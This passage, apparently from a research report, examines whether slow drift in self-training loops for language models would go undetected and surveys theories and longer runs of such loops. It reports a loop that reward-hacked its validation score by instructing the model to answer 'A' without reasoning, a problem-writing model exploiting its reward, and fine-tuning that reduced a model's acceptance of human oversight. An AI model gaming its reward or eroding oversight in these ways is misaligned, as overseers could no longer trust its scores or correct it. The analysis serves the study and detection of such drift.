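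But the drifts found in short studies are a biased sample of those that could occur, because researchers measured length, grades, variety and accuracy, where they had reasons to suspect trouble. Like the five studies compared earlier, none of these training experiments tested whether the model's values had changed.

Slow drift would be hard to find even with the right test. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge's final acceptance rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across repeated runs. A drift of one point per round would have added two points by the end of the experiment, which is hard to distinguish from that variation, but it would add thirty points over thirty rounds.

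## Could drift that compounds go unnoticed in a short study?

Yes, and so could drift that adds the same amount every round. Such drift can be too small to detect after three rounds but large after thirty. The calculations below illustrate this with invented rates of drift and a test of realistic size.

### How small a change can a test detect?

Suppose a model flatters the user on about half the prompts in a test of 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval 2.0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a rate as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. Here the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which is the typical gap between the measured rate and the rate the model would show on an unlimited supply of similar prompts.

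Now suppose self-training raises the rate by 0.3 points a round. After three rounds the total is 0.9 points, about half the standard error of a single measurement. The seed and final models are each measured with error, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger, about 2.5 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the study would report a difference about 6.5% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed.

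Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An unpaired comparison, which treats the two models' results as separate samples, needs about 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d² prompts per model to detect a change of size d. (The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detection.) Detecting a change of 0.9 points takes about 48,000 prompts per model. After thirty rounds, when the drift has reached 9 points, fewer than 500 would be enough.

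A study with 805 prompts would usually detect a total change of 7 points. By the formula, three rounds can therefore detect drift of about 2.3 points a round or more, but slower drift would usually go unnoticed. Some real changes are far bigger. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the acceptance rate rose by 22 points in two rounds.

Paired comparisons need fewer prompts. Both models answer the same prompts, and the analysis uses the difference on each one, so it no longer matters that some prompts invite more flattery than others. The number needed is about 7.85 × q/d², where q is the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ and d is the change to be detected. If they differ on 10% of prompts, detecting a change of 0.9 points takes about 9,700 prompts instead of 48,000. With 805 prompts, the smallest change a study would usually detect is about 3 points, which this drift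 would take ten or eleven rounds to produce.

Averaging several answers to each prompt also helps, because it reduces the randomness in the model's output. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between two models is about 11 points without pairing or averaging and 2 to 4 points with both. A researcher can therefore improve a study a great deal without adding rounds, though few self-training papers report comparisons of this kind.

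### How much do extra rounds help?

A study can also use the rounds between the first and the last by fitting a straight line to all the measurements. With K equally spaced measurements, the standard error of the line's slope is σ√(12/(K(K² − 1))), where σ is the standard error of one measurement. Three rounds give four measurements, counting the seed model. With σ at 1.8 points, the estimated drift per round has a standard error of about 0.8 points, more than twice the drift of 0.3. Thirty rounds give 31 measurements and a standard error of about 0.035 points, so the same drift would be obvious. The error falls about 22-fold because there are more measurements and they span more rounds. Fourteen rounds would be enough for an 80% chance of detection.

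That calculation assumes that the errors in different rounds are independent, which is rarely true because most studies reuse the same prompts in every round. If those prompts happen to invite a lot of flattery, every measurement is too high by a similar amount, and the slope hardly changes. Reuse helps here for the same reason that pairing does. But drift may affect some kinds of prompt more than others, and a test with too few of the affected kind will understate it in every round, which extra rounds can't correct. Wang makes a similar point about training curves, which show the noise in a model's answers but not the luck in choosing the questions.

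Randomness in training is often a bigger problem. Two runs of the same recipe produce different results if they use different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's chance decisions (unrelated to the seed model). In a self-training loop, each round starts from the previous round's result, so chance movements can also accumulate. Suppose that each round moves the flattery rate up or down at random by about 1 point, in addition to the drift of 0.3 points. After thirty rounds, the random movements have a combined standard deviation of about 5.5 points, against 9 points of drift. Even with a perfect test, a single run would often fail to distinguish the drift from the random movements. Going from three rounds to thirty would make the estimate of drift per round only about three times as precise, instead of 22 times. Running the whole loop four times with different seeds and averaging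 the results would halve the remaining error.

One point a round is a guess, but the spread it implies between three-round runs, about 1.7 points, is realistic. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI agents improve a 4-billion-parameter model and repeated the training with three seeds. Most of the standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports smaller standard deviations, about 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model and below 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

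Results from a large model can still vary between seeds. With a 35-billion-parameter model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a range of 7.7 points across three seeds, larger than the effect of any change it made to the data or training recipe. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one estimated effect of reinforcement learning was positive with two seeds and negative with the third. Most three-round studies train each model once, so a small change in their results could be drift or luck.

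Linked errors can also make a short run look worse than it should. In *Break Step* (2026), seven models trained repeatedly on their own output, using the same random seed for sampling in every generation. By the third generation, a measure of the variety of their wording had fallen to between 0.045 and 0.38. With a fresh seed for each generation, it stayed at 0.98 or above. Changing one line of code prevents this rapid collapse, but a researcher who overlooked the repeated seed would have blamed it on self-training.

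### Three rounds can't show how drift grows

Even when a study detects drift, researchers still have to work out how the drift will continue. The table gives three invented patterns of drift that are almost identical after three rounds.

| Pattern of drift | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 points every round | 0.7 points | 2.3 points | 7 points |
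| 0.2 points at first, growing by 15% a round | 0.7 points | 4.1 points | 87 points |
| 0.4 points at first, halving every round | 0.7 points | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

During the first three rounds, the steady pattern and the growing one differ by at most 0.03 points. An unpaired comparison would need more than 40 million prompts per model to detect a gap that small. With 805 prompts, it could detect a gap of about 7 points, which the two patterns would first exceed in round 16.

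The figure of 87 points shows how fast compounding works, but a real rate that started near 50% couldn't rise that far, because it would reach 100% first. Other limits might apply much earlier, for instance if the model runs out of ways to flatter people or the judge begins to penalise flattery. The halving pattern would be harmless, and it fits the first three rounds about as well as the others do. So a short run can't justify either alarm or confidence about round thirty. To choose between the patterns, a researcher needs either a longer run or a good theoretical reason to expect one of them.

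Drift can also go unnoticed in longer runs because of what the researchers compare, who does the grading and what they measure.

### Comparing each model only with its predecessor

If each new model only has to be about as good as the last, small losses can add up without any check failing. Biostatisticians call this bio-creep, after drug trials that only require each new drug to be not much worse than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating.

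Sensitivity is the share of sick people the software identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 points. Each simulated update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. Under an approval policy that required comparison only with the last approved version, the software ended up significantly worse on both.

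Comparing each version with the original, the obvious remedy, can also fail. In a second simulation, the proposed updates improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A policy that used only the original as its benchmark behaved much like one that approved everything, presumably because even a declining version could still beat a weak starting point. Feng and colleagues controlled bio-creep by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. But in the second simulation, the less strict policy of comparing each update only with its predecessor had the best average performance, because it approved good updates more readily.

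Noise can cause a similar slide even when every accepted change must raise the score. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small language models worked under instructions that another model repeatedly revised, and a greedy rule accepted any revision that scored higher on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run. Between 72% and 100% of those revisions didn't help on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy over the run.

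ZayxShawn replaces the greedy rule with a test based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets only on problems that exactly one of the two versions solves. The wealth rises by half when the new version solves the problem and falls by half when the old one does. The loop accepts a revision only if the wealth reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the new version is no better. This guarantee holds no matter when the test stops, which makes the test convenient for a loop that runs unattended. But the guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so a run that tries 100 useless revisions could still accept five of them on average.

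### A judge that drifts with the model

A flat or rising score is weak evidence that a model isn't getting worse if the judge grows more lenient, as the Meta-Rewarding judge did. If a model's answers got worse by a tenth of a grade each round and its judge became more lenient at the same rate, the average score would stay level, and more rounds would strengthen the false impression that quality was stable.

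An outside judge that never changes avoids this, even if it is far from perfect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a judge's biases cancel when it grades a model before and after a change, as long as the biases stay the same. The exception is a change the judge can't recognise, such as an increase in flattery too subtle for it to detect.

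When the judge has to change, researchers can keep regrading a fixed set of answers, known as anchors, to see whether its standard has shifted. But constant checking can cause false alarms. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a common method that repeats an ordinary significance test after every observation gave false alarms on 67% to 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. A betting test, similar in principle to the one in *PACE*, kept false alarms under control and still caught subtle shifts that a more careful traditional method missed.

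Anchors can also go out of date. If they all resemble the seed model's answers, a judge might grade them correctly but still grade answers in the newer model's style too leniently.

### Qualities that nobody measures

Averages can hide drift even in qualities that a study does measure. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The experiment is a useful test of drift detection because the cause of the drift was known, although it didn't involve self-training. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But the share of answers in which the model declined to seek unnecessary resources or influence fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of human oversight fell by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

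Test results also depend on whether the model can reason before answering. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, the Qwen model looked no worse than a version trained only on correct advice when it could reason first. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 30 points less often than that version did. A study that tested only one setting would have missed this difference, which matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

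Kaplan also calculated how large a drift had to be for the tests to detect it 80% of the time. The threshold was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and oversight, with 30 questions each in six different wordings, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests, with 35 questions. At 0.3 points a round, a model would take 10 to 37 rounds to drift by 3 to 11 points, so adding a safety test to a three-round study would not be enough to detect drift this slow.

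Tracking more signals helps only if they respond to the drift that occurs. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a 15-round run in which four common warning signals missed a fall in accuracy. A composite such as the Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* (2026) also depends on which components its designers chose.

A benchmark can even miss part of the ability it was built to measure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a loop that scores programs under a time limit and accepts only those that beat their predecessor. The paper proves that the score can rise with every update while the number of tasks the program would eventually solve falls. For example, the loop might replace a program that can solve 90 tasks, ten of them within the limit, with one that can solve 80, twenty within the limit. The benchmark score would double, and comparing the new program with the seed would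 be just as misleading. The paper suggests periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. It does not establish how fast drift could grow if the loop adapted to the schedule of those checks.

### A 40-round study of when to stop

The betting approach can also monitor a whole run. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) used it to decide when a loop should stop and which version to keep. The main experiments used SkillOpt, which repeatedly revises a document of instructions for a language model. SkillOpt doesn't change the model's weights, so results may differ for loops that train the model itself.

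In each round, the system proposes a new version of the document, and both versions attempt the same validation questions. The paired outcome for each question is +1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 otherwise. SkillOpt keeps the version with the higher score. The stopping test uses outcomes from both accepted and rejected proposals, because the current version's accuracy doesn't change after a rejection and so can't show how close the proposals are to beating it.

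**Restarted bets.** The test checks whether a new proposal can still be expected to raise accuracy by at least 1 point. An imaginary gambler bets that it can't. Each question multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(0.01 − X), where X is the question's outcome and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.4, an improvement cuts the wealth by about 40% and a loss raises it by about 40%. A tie raises it by 0.4%, so 200 ties more than double it. In the main experiments, λ adjusts to past results.

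A single gambler would lose nearly all its wealth during good early rounds, which would delay the alarm once progress stopped. The system therefore adds a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at the start of every round and tracks whichever is currently richest.

The loop stops when the richest gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is a setting that controls false alarms. Yin and colleagues used 0.05, which puts the threshold at 20. With 200 validation questions and λ at 0.4, four rounds of nothing but ties would reach it. If worthwhile improvement never ends, the average wait for a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 20 rounds. That guarantee is modest for a loop with a budget of 40, and a lower δ would strengthen it but make the loop stop later.

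The alarm comes some time after progress has ended, because evidence takes time to build up. The system therefore estimates that progress ended in the round when the richest gambler started, and returns the version from just before that round.

On SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, the alarm came at round 4 of 40, and the system returned the version from round 1. Stopping at round 4 used 91.6% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the full run. On 1,400 new questions, the round 1 version scored 82.43%, and the version selected by the full run scored 82.00%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.10 to +1.96 points, so the two versions are about equally good.

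Stopping early may have slightly hurt performance elsewhere. On GSM8K, the early version did worse with all three models tested, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, though none of these differences was significant by itself.

On LiveMath, a set of maths questions, the loop made an early gain and then very little progress for many rounds. In round 16, it accepted instructions telling the model to answer "A" without reasoning, and the validation score jumped because "A" was so often the correct choice. A study that ended after three rounds, or even fifteen, would have missed this reward hacking. The stopping test had triggered at round 8 and returned the version from round 1.

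However, the test stopped because worthwhile gains had ended, not because it had detected the reward hacking. If the same instructions had appeared in round 2, the jump in the score would have looked like excellent progress, making an alarm less likely.

The SpreadsheetBench run shows the opposite risk, that of stopping too soon. Validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with further gains as late as round 11 after an apparent plateau. Someone watching only the accuracy curve could have mistaken the plateau for the end of the improvement, but the stopping test did not trigger.

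In all of these runs, the test checked whether accuracy had stopped improving. It did not check for drift in values, so it would not stop a loop that became both more accurate and more manipulative every round. Researchers could make the same kind of bet on other paired outcomes, such as whether the newest version and the seed model each refuse a harmful request. They would have to choose those requests in advance, and with only a few dozen of them, a slow decline in refusals could still take many rounds to detect.

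## What do mathematical models predict for long runs?

Mathematical theories of self-training differ in their predictions for long runs. Several predict that a loop will level off, one predicts that error will grow for as long as the loop runs, and one allows a sudden switch from a healthy model to a collapsed one.

### A model that rewards its own confidence

The most direct guarantee for self-rewarding loops comes from *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer. The analysis tracks the model's most probable answer to each prompt. Its central quantity, κ, is the average over prompts of 1 divided by that answer's probability. If that probability is 1% on every prompt, κ is 100. Long answers make κ very large. If the most probable answers are all 100 tokens long and none of their tokens has a probability above 90%, κ is at least about 38,000.

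On some problems, any single-round algorithm that trains on n examples will leave the favourite at 50% probability or less for at least roughly a √(κ₀ log|Π| / n) fraction of prompts. Here κ₀ is the seed model's κ, and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. One round is therefore unreliable in the worst case when κ₀ is about as large as n.

The guarantee for T rounds is an upper bound. The share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

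1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

In this formula, c is the lowest probability that the favourite has on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets depends on T, and each round divides it by the same factor. With 4,000 examples a round, a κ₀ of 100 and a c of 0.01, the bracketed sum is 20 after one round, 13.7 after two, 11.4 after three and 10.5 after four, and it approaches a floor of 10. The formula therefore predicts quick improvement followed by a plateau.

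The paper's definitions support only a weaker claim than its conclusion that repeated rounds overcome a poor seed. Since c is a minimum over all rounds, including the seed's, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent one, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A seed with very low confidence also makes c small, which increases the permanent term.

For drift, the bigger problem is how the theorem defines success. The guarantee concerns the model's confidence in the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is correct or what anyone wanted. If the seed model slightly prefers flattery to candour, the exact form of the update makes flattery more likely every round, and this counts as success under the theorem. The theorem also does not cover a judge that grades by written instructions and prefers answers the model rarely gives.

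### Majority votes make the favourite certain

Rewarding agreement has a similar effect. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) analysed majority-vote rewards like the one in *R-Zero*. In their analysis, training drives the probability of the most common answer to one. If that answer is wrong, the reward still rises as the model converges on it.

The proof assumes that each answer has its own adjustable score and that the penalty for moving away from the seed model is negligible. Only the leading answer earns a reward, so each update raises its log-probability, which can't exceed zero. The proof doesn't rule out that the log-probability stops rising before it gets close to zero. With two answers, this is easy to rule out, because the push towards the leading answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability, and stays positive until p reaches 1.

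A theorem in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) limits how fast the model can shift toward its majority answer. If each round trained the model all the way to the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the previous version, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round, where β is the strength of the closeness penalty. Real training gets only part of the way there. The table starts from a question that the model answers one way 55% of the time and another way 45% of the time. One column uses the full update with β at 1, and the other assumes that the odds grow by only 10% a round.

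| Round | Leader's share, full update | Leader's share, odds growing 10% a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 77% | 57% |
| 3 | 96% | 62% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% |

If the 45% answer is correct, slow training lowers accuracy on this question from 45% to 38% after three rounds and to about 4% after thirty.

The theorem also assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which is a poor assumption for a split this close. With nine samples, the 45% answer wins the vote about 38% of the time. A few early wins could put it in the lead, and training would then reinforce it instead. With 1,000 samples, the chance that it wins a vote is below 0.1%.

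Across a whole test, the model predicts that accuracy will level off at the share of questions on which the early majority was right. It does not explain why accuracy in actual majority-vote runs often rises and then falls, probably because it treats questions separately, while real questions share the same weights. When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time and with a confidence reward, the top answer changed between right and wrong on only three, which fits the theory. But when they trained on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Training on one question can evidently change the answer to another, and a theory that treats questions separately can't predict when that change will be for the worse.

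### Why recovery can be harder than prevention

Developers often try to prevent this kind of collapse with exploration, meaning any term that encourages the model to keep its answers varied. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how much exploration is needed. They consider one question with n ≥ 3 possible answers. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and exploration of strength c pulls the answers towards equal probability.

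Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others are equally likely. In the simplest version of the equations, the leader's advantage over an equal share grows at the rate

n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M) − c,

and it shrinks when this rate is negative. With ten answers, the first part is 0.10 when all are equally likely. It peaks at about 0.28 when the leader has half the probability, then falls as the leader nears certainty. That produces three regimes:

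- **Below 0.10**, any small lead grows until one answer dominates.
- **Between 0.10 and 0.28**, the outcome depends on the start. At a strength of 0.2, a leader that starts below about 24% fades away, while one that starts above it ends up at about 76%.
- **Above 0.28**, every lead disappears and the model picks among the ten answers at random.

The upper boundary is a fold, a point where a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. If a developer slowly strengthens exploration in a collapsed model, the leader's share falls smoothly to 50% and then drops abruptly to 10%. Weakening exploration again doesn't bring the leader back until the strength falls below 0.10. Keeping a healthy model's answers nearly equal therefore takes a strength of just over 0.10, while a collapsed model needs almost three times as much to recover. Recovery takes more because a dominant answer gets a high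 reward just for being common, and exploration has to pull its share down through the point where this self-reinforcement is strongest.

Hwang and Hwang tested the fold on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. Corrected for the number of samples, the theory predicted recovery at a strength of 0.243. When they raised the strength gradually, a collapsed model recovered within one measurement of that point in all four runs. When they held the strength constant, the model recovered sooner than predicted, perhaps because the questions shared weights.

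In a 200-step test on 128 competition maths problems, between 66% and 79% of eligible problems collapsed onto one answer without a bonus for rare answers. With the bonus set just above its predicted threshold, at most 2% had collapsed by the end. The same bonus failed when added after GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The theory predicted this too, because exploration then needs to be two to three times stronger. No model in the test started out collapsed, so the results support the theory's predictions about preventing collapse but not about recovering from it.

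The bonus prevented collapse but lowered accuracy on first attempts, which was 36.5% with it and 48.1% without it. The model with the bonus was still more likely to find a correct answer somewhere in 32 attempts. In this theory, exploration that treats all answers alike also preserves their order from most to least likely, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but can't turn it into the majority.

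### Replacing old data or keeping it

Other mathematical models leave out the judge and describe a model that trains on its own output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) trained each new model on samples from the previous one, kept the amount of data fixed, and found that quality declined from one generation to the next. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) objected that developers rarely discard all their old data, and compared keeping that data with replacing it.

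The analysis covers linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model trains on real data, and each later one trains on labels that the previous model produced, with fresh noise added. Let A be the first model's expected error, which equals σ²d/(m − d − 1) for noise variance σ², d input variables and m examples per round. If new data replace old, the nth model's expected error is nA. If data accumulate, it is A(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65A. The data added in round i make up 1/i of the data accumulated by then, and the error depends on the square of that share, so their noise adds only A/i².

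If developers discard the old data and generate a larger synthetic set at each iteration, the error still grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of the number of iterations.

| Data policy | Error of model 3 | Model 10 | Model 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with the same amount | 3A | 10A | 30A |
| Replace with a growing amount | 1.8A | 2.9A | 4.0A |
| Keep everything | 1.4A | 1.5A | 1.6A |

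Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that small language models trained on children's stories behaved much as the theory predicts. Test error rose when they replaced the earlier data each round and stayed level or fell when they kept it. Other kinds of model matched the theory less closely. Replacing the data made a model of molecular shapes worse mainly in the first synthetic round, with little change afterwards. In an image model, error kept rising slowly even when they kept all the data.

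The formulas above describe averages, which a few runs with very large errors could dominate. *Context Collapse* (2026) analyzes individual runs for linear regression and also lets the inputs vary from round to round. In its model, error grows without limit in practically every run when new data replace the old, but almost surely does not when data accumulate.

None of this protects a loop against a biased judge, because a consistent preference doesn't cancel as data accumulate, as random noise partly does. Suppose the judge's choices shift some trait, such as answer length, by an amount b relative to the model that wrote the answers. If each model trains only on the latest answers, the 30th model has moved by 29b. If each model trains on equal batches from every round, including the original data, the drift slows but doesn't stop. Model n then moves b/n further than its predecessor, so the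 30th has moved by about 3b.

### A ceiling set by the gap between solver and verifier

Many self-training loops rely on models being better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, built a model of this gap. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of a single answer. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the same quantity for the answer that the model selects from several attempts. Lower values are supposed to mean greater ability. The equations are

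dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE,

where t is training time and E is a driving force that grows with the gap U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up and the force weakens. If E is a linear function of the gap, both uncertainties approach their limits exponentially, with each epoch closing the same fraction of the remaining distance. A larger initial gap leaves the solver with a lower final uncertainty.

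The curves fit ten epochs of training well, with R² above 0.9 for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. This supports the equations less than the high R² suggests, because a flexible curve with a ceiling will fit almost any series that improves and then slows. The equations also can't produce a collapse, since neither uncertainty can rise. A model that grows confident in wrong answers would also score as more capable on this measure, although accuracy on the training questions did rise in these experiments.

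Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning it describes the pattern without deriving it from how neural networks learn. They suggest fitting the curve to the first few epochs to decide how long to train. That is risky with only a few measurements. An exponential curve through Yuan and colleagues' three win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 has a ceiling of about 88%. If the last win rate had been one percentage point lower, which is well within its margin of error, the ceiling would be about 31%.

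### Iterated learning forgets the seed

An older theory comes from research on how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a chain of learners, each of whom infers a language from the previous learner's speech. All of them start with the same prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before they hear any evidence. Each learner updates the prior by Bayes' rule and adopts a language at random according to the updated probabilities.

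Over many generations, the probability that a given language is in use converges to its prior probability, whatever language the chain began with. A little information about the previous speaker's language is lost at each step, and learners rely on their prior to make up for it. But if learners always adopt the most probable language, the chain can exaggerate their prior preferences.

The convergence can be slow. Suppose there are two languages, and the prior gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. The chain starts with B, each learner hears five words, and each word is typical of the speaker's language 90% of the time. The chance that the chain is using A is 9% after three generations and 57% after thirty, and it approaches 80% in the long run.

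The theory best matches a self-training loop that restarts from the same base model every round and trains only on the latest answers. The "prior" would then be whatever the base model and the training method favour. The theory fits less well when each round continues from the previous round's weights, because the learner itself changes. It also leaves out the selection pressure from a judge that chooses which answers to keep.

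### Models that agree early and part later

Over three rounds, many of these theories predict a similar small movement in one direction. In the exploration model, early data may reveal little about the long run. For example, two loops with ten possible answers could have exploration set at 0.09 and 0.11, on either side of the lower boundary. Each starts with one answer 0.1 points above an equal share. After three units of training time, the lead is about 0.103 points in the first loop and 0.097 in the second, a difference that no realistic test could detect. After 300 units, the lead has grown at least twentyfold in the first loop and almost vanished in the second.

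The theories differ more clearly on whether the seed matters in the long run. Under majority voting, two seed models with different clear favourites stay apart and become more certain, while under iterated learning they end up with the same mixture of habits. Researchers could test this by running the same loop from two different seeds and checking whether the results converge. But in the language example, after three generations, a chain that began with A would still be using it about 98% of the time, and one that began with B would have switched only 9% of the time. A three-round experiment would therefore probably seem to support majority voting even if iterated learning were correct.

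## What happened when training loops were run for longer?

In most of the longer published runs, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. It peaked after one to nine rounds, or after several hundred steps in runs without separate rounds. Two loops were still improving slightly when their experiments ended, one after six rounds and one after nine. None of these runs, though long for the field, went past fifteen rounds.

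### R-Zero after its third round

The main results for R-Zero come from three rounds, which gave the solver 45 training steps. Over those rounds, the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 43 to 49. Huang and colleagues then kept the loop running to see how long the improvement would last. Accuracy eventually fell at every model size they tried. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The 4B model, the largest in this test, improved for three rounds and dropped in the fourth.

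That drop was about 2.6 points, more than twice the combined gain from the second and third rounds. The model still scored about 4 points above its seed, because most of the improvement had come in the first round.

The most likely cause is the falling quality of the pseudo-labels. The researchers used outside models to check how often the solver's majority answers were right. With GPT-4o's answers as the reference, accuracy was 79% in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three. A second check, using Gemini, gave lower figures for the 4B model, at 71%, 56% and 49% in the first three rounds and 42% in round four. The two checks differ by up to 14 points, so the true share of wrong labels is uncertain, but accuracy fell steeply in both.

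Part of this fall follows from the design. The challenger gets a higher reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and its questions became harder. When the researchers tested the solver from round one on each round's questions, it scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. A majority vote is less reliable on harder questions, so the reward that keeps the questions useful also makes the labels less accurate.

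Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the only cause of the decline, and suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases. In round one, the labels were almost equally accurate for the 0.6B model (70.6%) and the 4B model (71.0%). The smaller model declined after that round, while the larger one kept improving until its labels were only 48.8% accurate. But wrong labels might harm a larger model less. Giving both models correct answers to the same questions would help to separate the two explanations.

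The researchers also tried having a single model both write and answer the questions. The table compares this version with the standard one for the 4B model, with labels checked by Gemini.

| Round | Two models: maths score | Two models: correct labels | One model: maths score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
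| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Using separate models for the two roles delayed the decline by two rounds but did not prevent it. A three-round study would have shown the decline in the single-model version but not in the standard one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the single-model version declined sooner because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

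### Six loops over fifteen rounds

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* ran six loops for fifteen rounds on a 4B Qwen3 model, the most rounds of any of these tests. The loops were R-Zero; R-Diverse, which resembles R-Zero but penalises repetitive data; *Absolute Zero*, which trains on coding tasks; STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions; SPIN, which trains a model to tell its own answers from human-written ones; and a plain loop that the researchers built, with no data filtering.

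| Loop | Best round | Accuracy in that round | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| STaR | 9 | 45.4% | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| *Absolute Zero* | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% |

All six loops peaked and then declined by 4 to 14 points. A three-round study of any of them would have ended before the peak, so it would have missed the decline and underestimated how good the model could become.

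The run in which four common warning signals failed was the plain loop. The paper's main text calls it R-Zero, but the appendices identify it as the plain loop and list R-Zero's results separately. The difference matters because the plain loop checked answers against ground truth, so its reward did not depend on a judge or a majority vote, yet it still lost a third of its peak accuracy. In Zhong and colleagues' five-round test, two older methods also fell from their peak accuracy, but by less.

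Accuracy fell not only on first attempts but also when the model had eight attempts at each problem. It solved 75.4% of 500 unseen problems this way after round four and 55.6% after round fifteen. The average number of different correct solutions it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Training had made the model repeat a smaller set of solutions, and eight attempts were no longer enough for it to solve some problems it could solve before.

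The decline must have begun before round nine, the starting point given in the paper, because accuracy at round eight was already down to 38.3%, 4.7 points below the peak.

Huang and colleagues' 4B R-Zero model performed best after round three, but the rerun from the same base model peaked after round nine. The rerun used the official code, but its own data-generation budget and answer-checking procedure. A developer who copied a stopping point from a paper could therefore stop far too early or too late.

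Accuracy also rose and then fell with a Llama model and on programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on maths peaked at 45.2% after round five and ended at 37.8%. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on programming problems peaked at 59.1% after round six and ended at 51.7%.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* reviews earlier work that traced similar failures to different parts of the loop. Bailey and colleagues attributed a plateau in long self-play runs to a problem-writing model that exploited its reward. Pu and colleagues found that the rule for admitting generated tasks into training mattered more for stability than the design of the reward. Lin found that accuracy rose and then collapsed during reinforcement learning on code, and that stopping early recovered part of the loss.

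### Running out of new information

The four signals that failed in the plain loop were the spread of the rewards, the model's uncertainty about its next word, and two measures of how varied its wording was. All four fluctuated without any clear change while accuracy fell. Variety shrank more in the solutions than in the wording. The researchers sampled solutions to a fixed set of problems and measured the entropy of the methods used, which is higher when a model spreads its attempts over more methods. This entropy fell by 36.5% between the accuracy peak and round fifteen.

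The paper's alternative is "learnable information gain", which measures how much one round's training data adds to the previous round's. The calculation has three steps:

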